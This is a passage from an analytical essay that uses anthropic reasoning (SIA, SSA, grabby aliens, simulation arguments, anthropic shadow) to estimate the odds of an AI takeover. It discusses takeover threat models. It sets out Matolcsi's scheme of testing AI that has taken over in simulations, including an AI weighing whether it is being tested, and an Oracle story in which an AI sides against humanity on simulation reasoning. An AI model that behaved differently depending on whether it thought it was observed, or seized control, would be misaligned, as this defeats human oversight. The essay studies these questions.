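Finnveden finds a universe full of successful civilizations, while Grace finds failures, because he deliberately leaves her conclusion out of his analysis. He considers only cases in which a fair share of civilizations expand, because otherwise nothing we do could affect the distant universe. Within those cases, the size of the share hardly affects his result. If it is ten times smaller, SIA makes civilizations like ours about ten times more common, so the number that expand stays about the same. An estimate of our own future does depend on that share, so his 95% should not reassure anyone about takeover.

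Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies several observer-counting rules to the same astronomical model. The model has eight unknowns, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, what share of civilizations expand, and how fast they do so. Cook updates on our appearance about 4.5 billion years into Earth's habitable period and on the absence of expanding civilizations around us.

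Under SIA he becomes almost certain that other civilizations will expand into the region we could reach. Under SSA, with a reference class of everyone in civilizations that haven't expanded, he is about 85% confident that none will. He also tries weighing possible worlds by how much our choices would matter in them. This gives the same picture as SIA for someone who cares about total welfare in the universe, and something closer to SSA for someone who cares about average welfare.

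| Model | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | Our date is typical, a form of SSA | Others control 40–50% of the universe now |
| Finnveden | SIA | Others reach 95% of our reachable universe before us |
| Olson and Ord | SIA | Credence in each share that expands is divided by that share |
| Cook | SIA | Almost certain that others will expand into our reachable region |
| Cook | SSA, civilizations that haven't expanded | About 85% confident that none will |

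The last two rows use the same planets, the same stars and the same prior, so the disagreement between them is entirely due to the rule. Cook also reproduces Olson and Ord's division by q under SIA. (Both he, in a comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, and Xu find that SIA no longer implies a late filter if expanding civilizations create simulated people like us.)

Cook's result under SSA is the opposite of Hanson and colleagues', although their assumption about our date amounts to SSA. He thinks they switched reference classes halfway. They estimate the number of hard steps by treating us as typical of civilizations on planets that last about as long as the Earth, but they conclude that we are early by comparing us with civilizations on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years. Someone who uses the larger class throughout should conclude that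 there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets are mostly uninhabitable. Our date is then unsurprising, so it needs no deadline to explain it. If we use the smaller class throughout, we aren't especially early either, because stars are forming ever more slowly and planets like ours will become rare within about 50 billion years.

As an example of a likely world, Cook takes the one that best fits our observations among a million random draws. In that world, about 2.5% of civilizations at our stage go on to expand, at 80% of the speed of light. About 7,000 expanding civilizations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they already hold 22% of it. Their light has reached 35% of that volume but not us, and the chance that it will reach us in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million. Someone who knew she lived in this world, but nothing else about her civilization,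 should put the chance of AI-led expansion from Earth at no more than 2.5%. She would not know how many of the 7,000 had kept control of their AIs.

Astronomers could still find out whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If these planets can, our early arrival becomes surprising again under SSA, and Cook's SSA calculation shifts towards expanding civilizations in our future. Under SIA, we should expect such civilizations either way. Neither finding would show who runs them, because Cook, like Hanson and colleagues, defines an expanding civilization by how it spreads, and he includes an AI that destroys its makers and then spreads.

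## If most observers like us are simulated

A civilization that controlled thousands of galaxies, whether people or AIs ran it, could use some of its computers to simulate people like us. If simulated people have experiences, they are observers too, and they might greatly outnumber the people in base reality, meaning a world that isn't a simulation. Someone in 2026 who asks how likely an AI takeover is would then also have to ask which of these worlds she is in.

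### Simulations run by people and by AIs

Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three claims is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run realistic simulations of its own past, civilizations that can run such simulations hardly ever do, or we are almost certainly living in one. He thinks the simulations would take only a small share of such a civilization's computing power. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate everything humans have ever thought by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. He doesn't claim that we are simulated. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom has put the probability at about 20% and that the philosopher David Chalmers has put it at about 25%.

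AIs that took over from humanity would have the same computers and might run simulations themselves. The count therefore has to include both outcomes, takeover and no takeover, rather than treat a takeover as just another way humanity could die out before running any simulations.

Let h be the share of civilizations at our stage that come through with people in control, and let a be the share in which AIs take over. Each civilization under human control eventually runs k₁ simulations of people at our stage, and the AIs from each takeover run k₂. If a simulation holds as many people as a real civilization, there are hk₁ + ak₂ simulated civilizations for every real one, and

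chance of being in base reality = 1 / (1 + hk₁ + ak₂).

The table uses the shares from an earlier example, in which 30% of civilizations fall to their AIs and 70% don't.

| k₁ (run by people) | k₂ (run by AIs) | Base reality | Simulation run by people | Simulation run by AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| 0 | 10 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 97.4% |

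SSA and SIA agree on these figures because the shares are known and everyone counted is assumed to be in our position. The simulations don't change what a person in base reality should expect. In every row, 30% of real civilizations fall, so her credence that hers will fall should be 30%.

This changes if she doesn't know the shares. Suppose that either 10% or 90% of civilizations are taken over by their AIs, with equal probability, and that the rest stay under human control. If k₁ is 10 and k₂ is 1,000, the total number of civilizations, real and simulated, is 110 per real civilization if the share is 10% and 902 if it is 90%. SIA therefore raises her credence in the 90% share from 50% to 89%. But the extra observers are all simulated, and the number of real civilizations is the same either way. So if she supposes she is in base reality, SIA leaves her credence in takeover at 50%.

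Under SSA, with a reference class of everyone at our stage, she gives shares of 10% and 90% even odds until she supposes that she is in base reality. A member of that class has a 1 in 110 chance of being in base reality if the share is 10%, but only 1 in 902 if it is 90%, so supposing that she is there favors the lower share.

| k₁ | k₂ | Takeover, if we are in base reality (SIA) | Takeover, if we are in base reality (SSA) |
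|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 50% | 19% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 81% |

Many people who estimate takeover risk assume that they aren't in a simulation. This assumption doesn't distort the estimate under SIA, but under SSA it can make the estimate much too high or much too low, depending on whether people or AIs would run more simulations.

### What takeover means for a simulated person

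If a person lives in a simulation run by AIs, then AIs have controlled her future since before she was born, and she objects to this or would if she knew about them. By that standard, the takeover has already happened, so she has no need to forecast it. She can still ask whether the AIs that companies in her world are building will take control there. The answer depends on what the simulators want to see and how long they keep the simulation running. If they switch it off as soon as an AI takes control, that AI's control won't last.

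Cook noted that simulations of people like us remove SIA's case for a late filter. A commenter on Cook's model replied that SIA still implies doom for *us*, since we are almost certainly in a simulation that won't last long, but no longer implies that many civilizations in base reality were doomed. Cook agreed, and suggested distinguishing the end of a simulation from an AI destroying the real Earth.

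Olson and Ord's division by q, the share of civilizations that expand, shows why both sides were right. Under SIA, the number of real civilizations like ours is proportional to 1/q. If each one that expands runs k simulations of people like us, the number of simulated civilizations is proportional to q × k × 1/q, which is just k. The weight on each value of q is therefore

1/q + k.

With a k of a million, the second term is much larger than the first. The person who gave 5% to the gloomy theory that only one civilization in a thousand expands now stays at 5%, instead of going to 98%. But if she assumes she is in base reality, only the 1/q term counts, and her credence in the theory is 98% again. So under SIA she should expect an early end either way, as the commenter said, because either the simulation will stop or real civilizations like hers rarely expand.

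### Who would run more of them

James Miller and Alexey Turchin (2025) argue in *Our Reality* that AIs would run far more simulations of us than people would. Their example is a paperclip maximizer, the standard imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would expect to meet other AIs as it spread through space, and would need to know what they valued and how heavily to arm itself. Evolved species vary less than the AIs they might build, so it could simulate many species on the verge of building AI and see what each one produced. Miller and Turchin predict that our simulation will end or restart once we lose control to an AI or make sure we never build one.

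They think this explains many facts, such as why we live just before superintelligence arrives and why we see no aliens. Most of these facts would be just as unsurprising if people ran the simulations. Suffering is an exception, since many people would think it wrong to create beings who suffer without knowing why, whereas a paperclip maximizer wouldn't care.

One commenter replied that an AI under human control would also want to know about its rivals, so the motive gives no reason to expect a takeover. Another pointed out that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, and that a much cruder model, perhaps with no conscious beings, might be enough to predict what kind of AI a species would build. Miller and Turchin list this possibility among the reasons they may be wrong.

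A participant in *are we so good to simulate*, a discussion on LessWrong, doubts that anyone would simulate us, because resources are finite and there are astronomically many things to do that take few resources. The reply there is that it would only take a few simulations, since as far as we know there is only one of us. The formula supports this reply, because an average of three simulations per real civilization would lower the chance of being in base reality to 25%.

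Harris expects hardly anyone to run simulations of people. Simulated people could run simulations of their own, and so could the people inside those. The computers in base reality would have to support every layer. Eventually someone would start one simulation too many, and the system might crash, or the people running it from a lower layer might shut it down to protect themselves. A civilization that didn't know whether it was simulated would therefore risk its own existence by running a simulation. Preston Greene had described the same danger in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. Harris adds that each civilization has a reason not to run simulations whatever the others do, unlike countries that are trying to cut emissions or give up nuclear weapons.

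I doubt that this brings the average down far enough. If one civilization in a thousand ignored the danger and ran a million simulations, the average would still be a thousand. The danger also comes from simulations that run long enough to produce further layers, and a simulation that stopped when an AI took over might never produce any. If everyone did hold back, everyone could infer that they were probably in base reality, where nobody could shut them down. Harris notes that Greene found the decision unstable for roughly this reason.

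### Whether simulated people are in our position

The formula also assumes that the simulated people have evidence like ours. Joe Carlsmith, who has criticized several versions of the simulation argument, imagines humanity running an enormous number of simulations, all of squid-people with tentacles. Someone who sees that she has human arms knows she isn't in any of them. Simulated humans would also differ from us, though less obviously. No historian will know which books were on her shelf in 2026, so no simulation her descendants run will contain that shelf. Since n counts only observers with exactly her evidence, it would exclude the people in those simulations.

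Carlsmith doesn't think she can avoid the argument so easily. Before she had seen anything, she would have had no reason to expect this bookshelf in the real 21st century rather than in any particular simulation of it. Suppose there is one real version and nine simulated ones. The shelf is equally likely to be in any of the ten, and seeing it doesn't help her tell them apart, so she should be 90% confident that she is simulated. The squids don't help her either, because some other species might be simulating humans who expect to simulate squids.

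Carlsmith is wary of this version as well, because it proves too much. Suppose all of someone's evidence shows that the universe is finite and otherwise lifeless, that simulations would take an impossible amount of resources, and that an asteroid is about to kill everyone. A vast civilization could still be running a trillion trillion simulations of people with exactly her evidence. Unless such a civilization was a trillion trillion times less likely to begin with than the world she seems to see, the argument implies that she should conclude she is in one of its simulations. Carlsmith notes that this closely resembles the Presumptuous Philosopher case. She can avoid the problem by comparing only worlds with equal numbers of observers, but then she can't use the argument to work out how likely it is that anyone runs simulations at all.

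*The Simulation Argument FAQ* discusses a related difficulty with the evidence for k₁ and k₂. We learn about the limits of computing from the world around us. If that world is a simulation, the computers outside it may work quite differently.

Most people who accept the argument only in part say that we are simulated *if* simulations are numerous, and then doubt that they are. Teruji Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, argues that a small chance of very many simulations is enough. Suppose that if a person is real, there is a 90% chance that there are no simulated people like her and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every real one. The expected ratio is then 10 to 1. Thomas compares three possibilities:

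- She is real and there are no simulated people, with a weight of 9.
- She is real and there are many simulated people, with a weight of 1.
- She is simulated, with a weight of 100, because in a world with many simulated people they outnumber the real ones by 100 to 1.

The odds that she is simulated are therefore 100 to 10, the same as the expected ratio.

Carlsmith answers that she should give up the 10%. If she accepts that hardly anyone in a world full of simulations is real, she should no longer think it at all likely that she is real *and* that such simulations exist. Suppose instead that the 10% was her credence in such a world before she considered whether she was simulated. Then nearly all of that 10% goes to her being simulated, and the odds are about 9 to 1 that she is real.

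This is largely the disagreement between SIA and SSA again. Suppose her evidence about technology supports a 10% credence in a world with many simulations. SIA multiplies that world's weight by 101 because it contains 101 times as many people like her, which gives Thomas's odds of 10 to 1 that she is simulated. SSA, with a reference class of people at our stage, leaves the credence at 10%, so she is probably real.

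Thomas also rejects the common belief that running simulations should make us more confident that we are in one. Suppose a real civilization runs 100 simulated worlds, and the people in each run 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. Someone who discovers that her world contains simulations learns that it is one of the other 101, which raises the chance that she is in base reality from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

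### Ten planets for one

So far the simulators have had no particular interest in what happens to us. In Matolcsi's proposal, which came up earlier, their purpose is to protect people in less fortunate worlds. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* sets out how this would work:

1. A successful civilization, with much of the universe at its disposal, simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
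2. In some of them an AI does take over, and the simulators watch what it does next.
3. The AI passes the test if it stops anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leaves people alone, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
4. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it fails, they stop it, and the most it can hope for is a server to run on.

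An AI that takes over in base reality can't tell that it isn't being tested. Let p be its credence that it is in one of these simulations, and suppose that it is otherwise in base reality and values every planet equally. By sparing people it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one, the Earth, if it isn't. It should spare them if

10p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/11.

A credence of just over 9% is therefore enough. Once the AI has bound itself to the commitment, it can conquer the rest of the universe. It will gradually realize that it was in base reality all along, but by then it can't go back on the commitment.

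The number of simulations needed depends on how many civilizations succeed. If a fraction h succeed, a fraction a fall to AI, and each successful civilization simulates k takeovers, the odds that an AI is being tested are hk to a. These odds have to exceed 1 to 10. If 70% of civilizations succeed and 30% fall, one simulation for every 23 successful civilizations is enough. If only one in a million succeeded, each would have to run 100,000 simulations and give away a million planets. If the fraction were Soares's 2⁻⁷⁵, each would have to give away about 4 × 10²² planets. In general, the people who succeed have to give up slightly more than one planet for each Earth that an AI spares. Matolcsi says openly that there is no trick in this, and that people in luckier worlds would be giving up planets for those in unluckier ones.

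The proposal could change how many people survive a takeover, but it hardly changes how likely a takeover is, because the AI still keeps the universe. Matolcsi sees one exception, for an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task. The simulators could promise it certain survival if it handed power to a new AI that served people and protected its predecessor, a 50% chance if it merely spared people, and at most 25% if it harmed them. Such an AI might give back control, and then its takeover wouldn't last. But he admits that it might instead conquer the universe and simulate its own youth many times, giving every copy eternal life.

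### Would an AI accept?

Soares sees no reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to people. They might equally reward an AI for being good at pursuing its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of people like us are the most obvious candidates to simulate this moment on Earth, and he hopes his post will be evidence of what they would want. He concedes that an AI might find so many other possible simulators that it ignores them all.

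A commenter added that an AI that had won could also run simulations of young AIs, and it would have far more resources for this than the few civilizations that succeeded. A young AI would then conclude that it was probably in a simulation run by such an AI.

But if an AI gains nothing either way in simulations run by AIs, those simulations don't affect its choice. Sparing people still gains it ten planets in simulations run by people and loses it one in base reality, so the choice depends on the relative likelihood of these two cases. The counter-simulations would work if the AI considered only its most probable situation, or if the simulators rewarded it for refusing to spare people. The commenter also doubted that such a contest would matter, because an AI that wanted paperclips should care only about how likely people had been to win and how much they would give it.

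Some AIs might not take the argument seriously. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a tangible planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen. He guesses that such an AI couldn't plan a takeover, but that seems doubtful. He himself mentions that some people are shrewd in politics and would never listen to an argument about simulations. An AI that did accept the argument might still kill a great many people on its way to power, because losing part of the ten planets would matter little to it compared with a better chance of winning.

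An AI that spares people may also lose more than one planet. If the fastest way to start expanding is to turn the whole Earth into a factory, leaving it habitable would delay the AI. Matolcsi cites an estimate by Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If other civilizations are expanding towards us, the loss could be up to one part in a hundred million. He thinks people would be willing to offer about one part in ten million, which is again ten times the loss, so the threshold would still be 1/11. A civilization could offer that much if success is common, but if only one in a million succeeded, its offers would total more than a hundredth of everything it owned.

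The commenters also asked why people who had come through safely would keep the promise. One compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on them.

His longest dispute with Soares was about whether simulators could match the range of AIs that arise naturally. Soares argued that they would have to choose from an exponentially large number of possible AIs, say 2ᴺ. Any particular AI would then be very unlikely to appear in a simulation, so it could be almost certain that it was real unless the simulators ran something like 2ᴺ simulations. They wouldn't have enough planets to give up ten for each.

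Matolcsi replied that any particular AI is just as unlikely to arise in base reality as in a simulation. Suppose that half of all civilizations succeed, and each of these simulates two takeovers. An AI that knows only this should be two-thirds confident that it is simulated. If it then learns the strength of gravity on its planet and the name of the person who built it, each fact is surprising, but equally surprising whether or not the AI is simulated, so it should remain two-thirds confident.

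By Bayes' rule, the odds that an AI is simulated are multiplied by the probability that a simulated AI would have these features, divided by the probability that a real one would. If the simulators' AIs are only as varied as natural ones, this ratio averages out to 1 and Matolcsi is right. If the simulators spread their efforts over a thousand times as many kinds of AI as nature produces, the ratio is 1 in 1,000 for an AI that can tell it is one of the natural kinds. Soares thinks that to match nature, the simulators would practically have to start from the Big Bang. Matolcsi thinks they could, if necessary, let life evolve on real planets and watch. I think Matolcsi has the stronger argument, because a young AI would know even less than the simulators about which kinds are natural. The two didn't settle the question, though each was willing to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide.

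### The oracle and the farmer

An AI and the people around it may disagree about whether their world is real, and both may be justified in their credences. Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (2024) illustrates this with a story about an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only makes honest predictions. Humanity asks it whether the President will approve of their decision ten years later if they go to war with their alien neighbours, and whether he will if they give in to the aliens' demands.

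Humanity would win by any normal calculation. But the Oracle reasons that simulating a single Oracle at a decisive moment, and nothing else, would take very little computing power, so it is probably in such a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation presumably wants to influence real Oracles' predictions. The Oracle concludes that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and would therefore show it an approving President only if humanity gave in. So it predicts that giving in will turn out better.

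A poor farmer on the border, whose planet now goes to the aliens, protests that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in such detail just to influence Oracles. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed beyond the one sentence it has heard from him.

Suppose there is one real world, one complete simulation of it, and a million simulations that contain only the Oracle. The Oracle should put the chance that it is in the real world at about one in a million. The farmer knows that he has a life and experiences, so he can rule out the million small simulations, and for him the chance is one in two. Both use the same rule, but the farmer has evidence that the Oracle lacks. Neal's principle that reasoners who share all their information should agree doesn't apply, because the farmer can't share the fact that he is conscious. If he tells the Oracle, it hears the same thing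 it would hear in a simulation without him.

Matolcsi mainly blames the question the Oracle was asked. The Oracle reported what was probable, but people needed to know which decision would be best, because much more depends on that decision if the world is real than if it is simulated.

The same difference in evidence could arise after a takeover. Matolcsi would prefer the people in his simulations to be unconscious, or actors from outside, so that nobody suffers. Suppose there are 100 such tests for every real takeover, and only one of the tests contains conscious people. The AI would be 99% confident that it was being tested, and would spare everyone. A woman who lived through the takeover and knew she was conscious should think the takeover equally likely to be real or simulated.

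## What survival so far, and expected survival, can show

As of 2026, no one has experienced an AI takeover. Humanity has also survived eighty years with nuclear weapons and, before that, some 200,000 years of volcanoes and asteroids. A long record without a fatal accident is normally evidence of safety. But only survivors can keep such a record, so some researchers think it is a poor guide to the worst dangers.

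### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, start with a single possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Let P be the chance that it happens in a given period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. The probability that survivors have an eruption in their past is then

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, this comes to 1/11. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high, so survivors who relied on their own history would underestimate it. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that for events that would certainly kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

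They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the set of events that nobody could find in their own past. An asteroid 100 kilometres across can't have hit the Earth in the last million years, or we wouldn't be here, so they argue that the absence of a crater that size doesn't show that such asteroids are rare. They also reject a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

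The bias affects only estimates that rest on the Earth's own record. Astronomers can avoid it, for example, by studying the rest of the galaxy to work out how often stars collide with black holes. Most estimates of takeover risk come from studying the technology and its makers, so the bias could hardly distort them. A takeover might also leave people alive to record it. Greenblatt guesses that only a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. That puts Q at 3/4, and with P at 1/2 the factor falls from 5.5 to about 1.2.

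### Surviving the Cold War

The anthropic shadow would still matter if it meant that survival could never be evidence of safety. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Suppose also that there is only one inhabited world, where a billion people live before the Cold War and another billion live after it if humanity survives.

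Someone who lives after the war knows that humanity survived, which had a 1% chance if the risk was high and a 90% chance if it was low. Every history that contains people like her has the same population, so SSA and SIA agree. Both assumptions shift the odds by a factor of 90 towards the low risk, so her credence in the high risk falls from 50% to 1.1%.

SSA and SIA give her different credences only before she knows when she lives. At that point, her credence in the high risk is 50% under SSA. Under SIA it is about 35%, because riskier worlds have fewer people on average. Learning that she lives after the war lowers both to 1.1%.

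Someone who accepts SSA may still expect a short future. Suppose that the same danger will return once, and that a trillion people will ever live if humanity survives it again. Under SIA, a person living between the two dangers should assign a probability of 1.1% to the high risk and 11% to extinction next time. Under SSA, that person should assign about 10% to the high risk and 98% to extinction. The SSA results are another case of the doomsday argument, which would apply even if the record of past disasters were complete.

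Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, explains what is wrong with the factor of 5.5. In his example, Jack belongs to a long line of Earthlings, one in each generation. He knows how deadly eruptions are and wants to know how often they happen. Thomas makes three claims:

- The fact that life has survived for so long is evidence that eruptions are rare.
- Given that life has survived, the number of eruptions in the record is evidence for a rate higher than the record shows.
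- These two effects cancel, so Jack should expect the true rate to be close to the recorded one.

For example, suppose Jack finds ten eruptions in 110 generations. Each had a 90% chance of killing everyone, and the true rate is either 1/2 or 1/11 per generation. Given that everyone survived, finding ten eruptions favours 1/2 by about 800,000 to 1. But surviving 110 generations favours 1/11 by about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1. Combining the two ratios, Jack is practically certain that the rate is 1/11, which matches the rate in the record. Thomas says that people who worry about the shadow consider only the first ratio, much as a doctor might look at a test result and forget how rare the disease is.

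He then introduces Jill, who lives on Mars and is in no danger of extinction. Jill studies the same record and could have found that everyone on Earth was dead, whereas Jack could not. Thomas argues that this makes no difference. Jack and Jill know all the same facts, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another. A person should respond to the evidence she has, whether or not she could have had different evidence.

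Thomas rejects a comparison that a defender of the shadow might make between Jack and a researcher who studies the Mediterranean diet by interviewing only people over a hundred. None of them has died of a heart attack, but that isn't evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found such people anyway. Thomas replies that it would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen them when they were young. I think he is right to reject the comparison, because nobody went looking for a planet with survivors and picked Jack from it.

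Thomas applies the same reasoning to a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall of the risk of human extinction from natural causes. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which favours a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. The three worried that this evidence might disappear if a species needs 200,000 years to become able to study its own past. Thomas answers that surviving that long is evidence of a low risk.

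So the absence of an AI takeover so far is ordinary evidence too, but very weak. Suppose a pessimist would have given existing AI systems a 2% chance of taking over by now, and an optimist 0.1%. Someone who started with even odds on the two views should now give the pessimist's view a 49.5% chance. The change is small because both expected no takeover by now. They disagree mainly about systems nobody has built yet.

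### Many Earths

The case for a selection effect is stronger if there are many Earths. In 1961 an American bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over North Carolina. In 1962 one officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba opposed firing its nuclear torpedo when others wanted to. In 1980 a missile exploded in Arkansas and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. In 1995 Russia briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack. If each of these incidents had an even chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all four was 1 in 16.

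Someone who believes in many worlds might say that this luck needs no further explanation, because most people alive today would live on the lucky Earths. Suppose a nuclear war kills 95% of a planet's population. If such a war has happened on half of all Earths, about 95% of the people now alive live on Earths that avoided it. Even if it has happened on 95% of Earths, slightly more than half of the people now alive live on Earths that avoided it. Historians on a lucky Earth would see deterrence appear to work, whether or not it usually does.

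Whether this argument succeeds depends on who is in the reference class. In the earlier Cold War example, the risk of extinction was either 99% or 10%, and here it is assumed to be the same on every Earth. The table gives the credence in the 99% risk for someone who lives after the war.

| Rule | One Earth | A thousand Earths |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting only people after the war | 1.1% | 50% |
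| SSA, counting people before and after | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| SIA | 1.1% | 1.1% |

With a thousand Earths, about 10 survive if the risk is high and 900 if it is low. Under SSA, someone who counts only people living after the war learns nothing about the risk from being one of them, since everyone in her class is. If she also counts the people who lived before the war, the share of her class in her position is 10 in 1,010 if the risk is high and 900 in 1,900 if it is low, so her survival strongly favours the low risk. SIA compares 10 with 900 directly, which also favours the low risk. The selection effect therefore removes all the evidence from survival only if there are many worlds and she uses SSA with a narrow class.

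Neal's test, that reasoners who share all their information should agree, counts against the narrow class. Suppose every Earth has a neighbouring Mars whose people are safe from the war. Martians who counted only Martians and saw a living Earth would favour the low risk by 90 to 1. Their friends on that Earth, who had the same information but counted only survivors of the war, would stay at even odds.

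The effect is also weaker when wars leave survivors. Suppose the risk of nuclear war was either 95% or 5%, with even odds, and a war kills 95% of people. Someone who counts everyone now alive on all the Earths, and finds that hers has had no war, should still lower her credence in the higher risk from 50% to 34%. Under SIA, her credence would fall to 5%.

Our survival is no less informative about the danger if other worlds exist. If ten million people each toss a coin ten times, some of them will almost certainly get ten heads, but each person who does still has evidence that her own coin is biased. Similarly, we would be about ten times as likely to get through four nuclear incidents if each had a 10% chance of causing a war as if each had a 50% chance. The incidents are good evidence that accidents happen often, and our survival is some evidence that they are less dangerous than they look.

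### What our own origin shows about AI

The choice between a narrow and a wide class also matters for an argument that AI is feasible. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

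Under SSA, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved therefore favours neither easy nor hard evolution. Under SIA, it favours easy evolution by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all the biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was easy. Shulman and Bostrom note that this may seem an objectionable way to settle a question in biology. The support SIA gives to easy evolution has a limit, because if intelligence were too common, other civilizations would have arrived before us.

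A follower of SSA can look for evidence that observer selection can't explain. Our ancestors had to evolve whatever intelligence requires, but other animals didn't have to. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, but octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants became clever separately from us too. This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is not extraordinarily hard.

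The earlier steps in the evolution of intelligence could still have been unlikely. All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, and as far as we know nervous systems evolved only once. Their brains might also work in ways that could never be extended to a human level, just as a chess program can't be extended to other problems.

The timing of evolution provides further evidence. Carter's hard steps should fall at roughly even intervals, and the Earth has about a billion habitable years left, which suggests that our ancestors passed fewer than eight of them. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one probably fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

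Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument for AI without destroying it. They also estimate that directly simulating the evolution of nervous systems would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second for a year. The fastest computer at the time could do 10¹⁶ a second, so engineers would need a much more efficient method than simulating evolution.

Progress in AI since then has made the evidence from octopuses less important. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s for AI that can do most economically valuable work. If evolution is still evidence against a technical barrier, it slightly raises the estimated risk of takeover, because such a barrier is one way humanity could avoid a takeover.

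### A digit of pi and seven coins

Believers in quantum immortality are sure that they *will* survive, since they expect to find themselves only in branches where they live. The usual example is a game of Russian roulette in which a quantum event decides whether the gun fires. After any number of rounds, the player is still alive in some branch. The physicist Euan Squires discussed this game in 1994, according to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*.

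The idea doesn't strictly need quantum mechanics. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) bases it on the assumptions that the universe is large enough for someone just like her to survive somewhere, and that a copy of her counts as her.

In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin describe a puzzle for people who accept this. Before going to sleep, a person guesses the tenth digit of π, which she doesn't know. During the night, a machine tosses seven quantum coins and kills her unless her guess was right or all seven land heads.

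To see how likely it is that she guessed right if she wakes up, suppose that 1,280 people do this. About 128 guess right, and all of them wake. Of the 1,152 who guess wrong, about 9, or one in 128, survive the coin flips. So about 128 of the 137 survivors guessed right, and a person who wakes should be 93.4% confident that she guessed the right digit.

A believer in quantum immortality can get a different answer by asking what she will experience. Her guess has a 90% chance of being wrong. If it is, then by her reasoning she is still certain to wake, because she will find herself in the branch where all the coins landed heads. She should therefore assign 90% probability to waking because of the coins and only 10% to waking because she guessed correctly.

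Both answers cause problems if she is certain she will wake. She knows that people who wake should be 93.4% confident in their guesses, so it seems she should already be that confident before she goes to sleep. But then she could learn any digit of π by threatening her own life. If she stays at 10%, she has to explain why her confidence should rise in the morning, when she already expected to wake.

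Without quantum immortality there is no puzzle, because her chance of waking is 10.7%, and 93.4% of 10.7% is the 10% she started with. Waking would be surprising, and it should make her more confident in her guess. A commenter on the post suggested repeating the experiment and having other people look up the digit whenever someone survives. They would find the guess correct about 93% of the time, so survivors who bet as if the chance were still 10% would lose a lot of money.

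Turchin thinks the two answers reflect different views of personal identity. On one view, the path from the person who fell asleep to a person who wakes is what matters, and nine out of ten people who fall asleep can survive only through the coins. On the other view, she should treat herself as a random member of the group that wakes, nearly all of whom guessed right. He thinks both views have strange consequences.

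### Whether the pessimist was wrong or lucky

The puzzle models the situation of people who expect AI to kill everyone. Suppose a pessimist gives herself a 10% chance of being wrong about the danger, and thinks that if she is right, humanity has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving by luck. The difficulty of alignment corresponds to the digit of π, since it is the same in every branch, and the luck corresponds to the coins. If she is still alive long after superintelligence arrives, she should be about 93% confident that she was wrong.

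Miller and Turchin think this affects what she should do now. If she cares about her reputation, she may want to support the pessimists publicly only if survivors will regard them as wise. Survivors will do so if humanity was obviously lucky, but not if the danger was never real. She might also want to buy shares in a company that relies heavily on AI if she expects both that AI will become extremely powerful and that people will survive it by luck.

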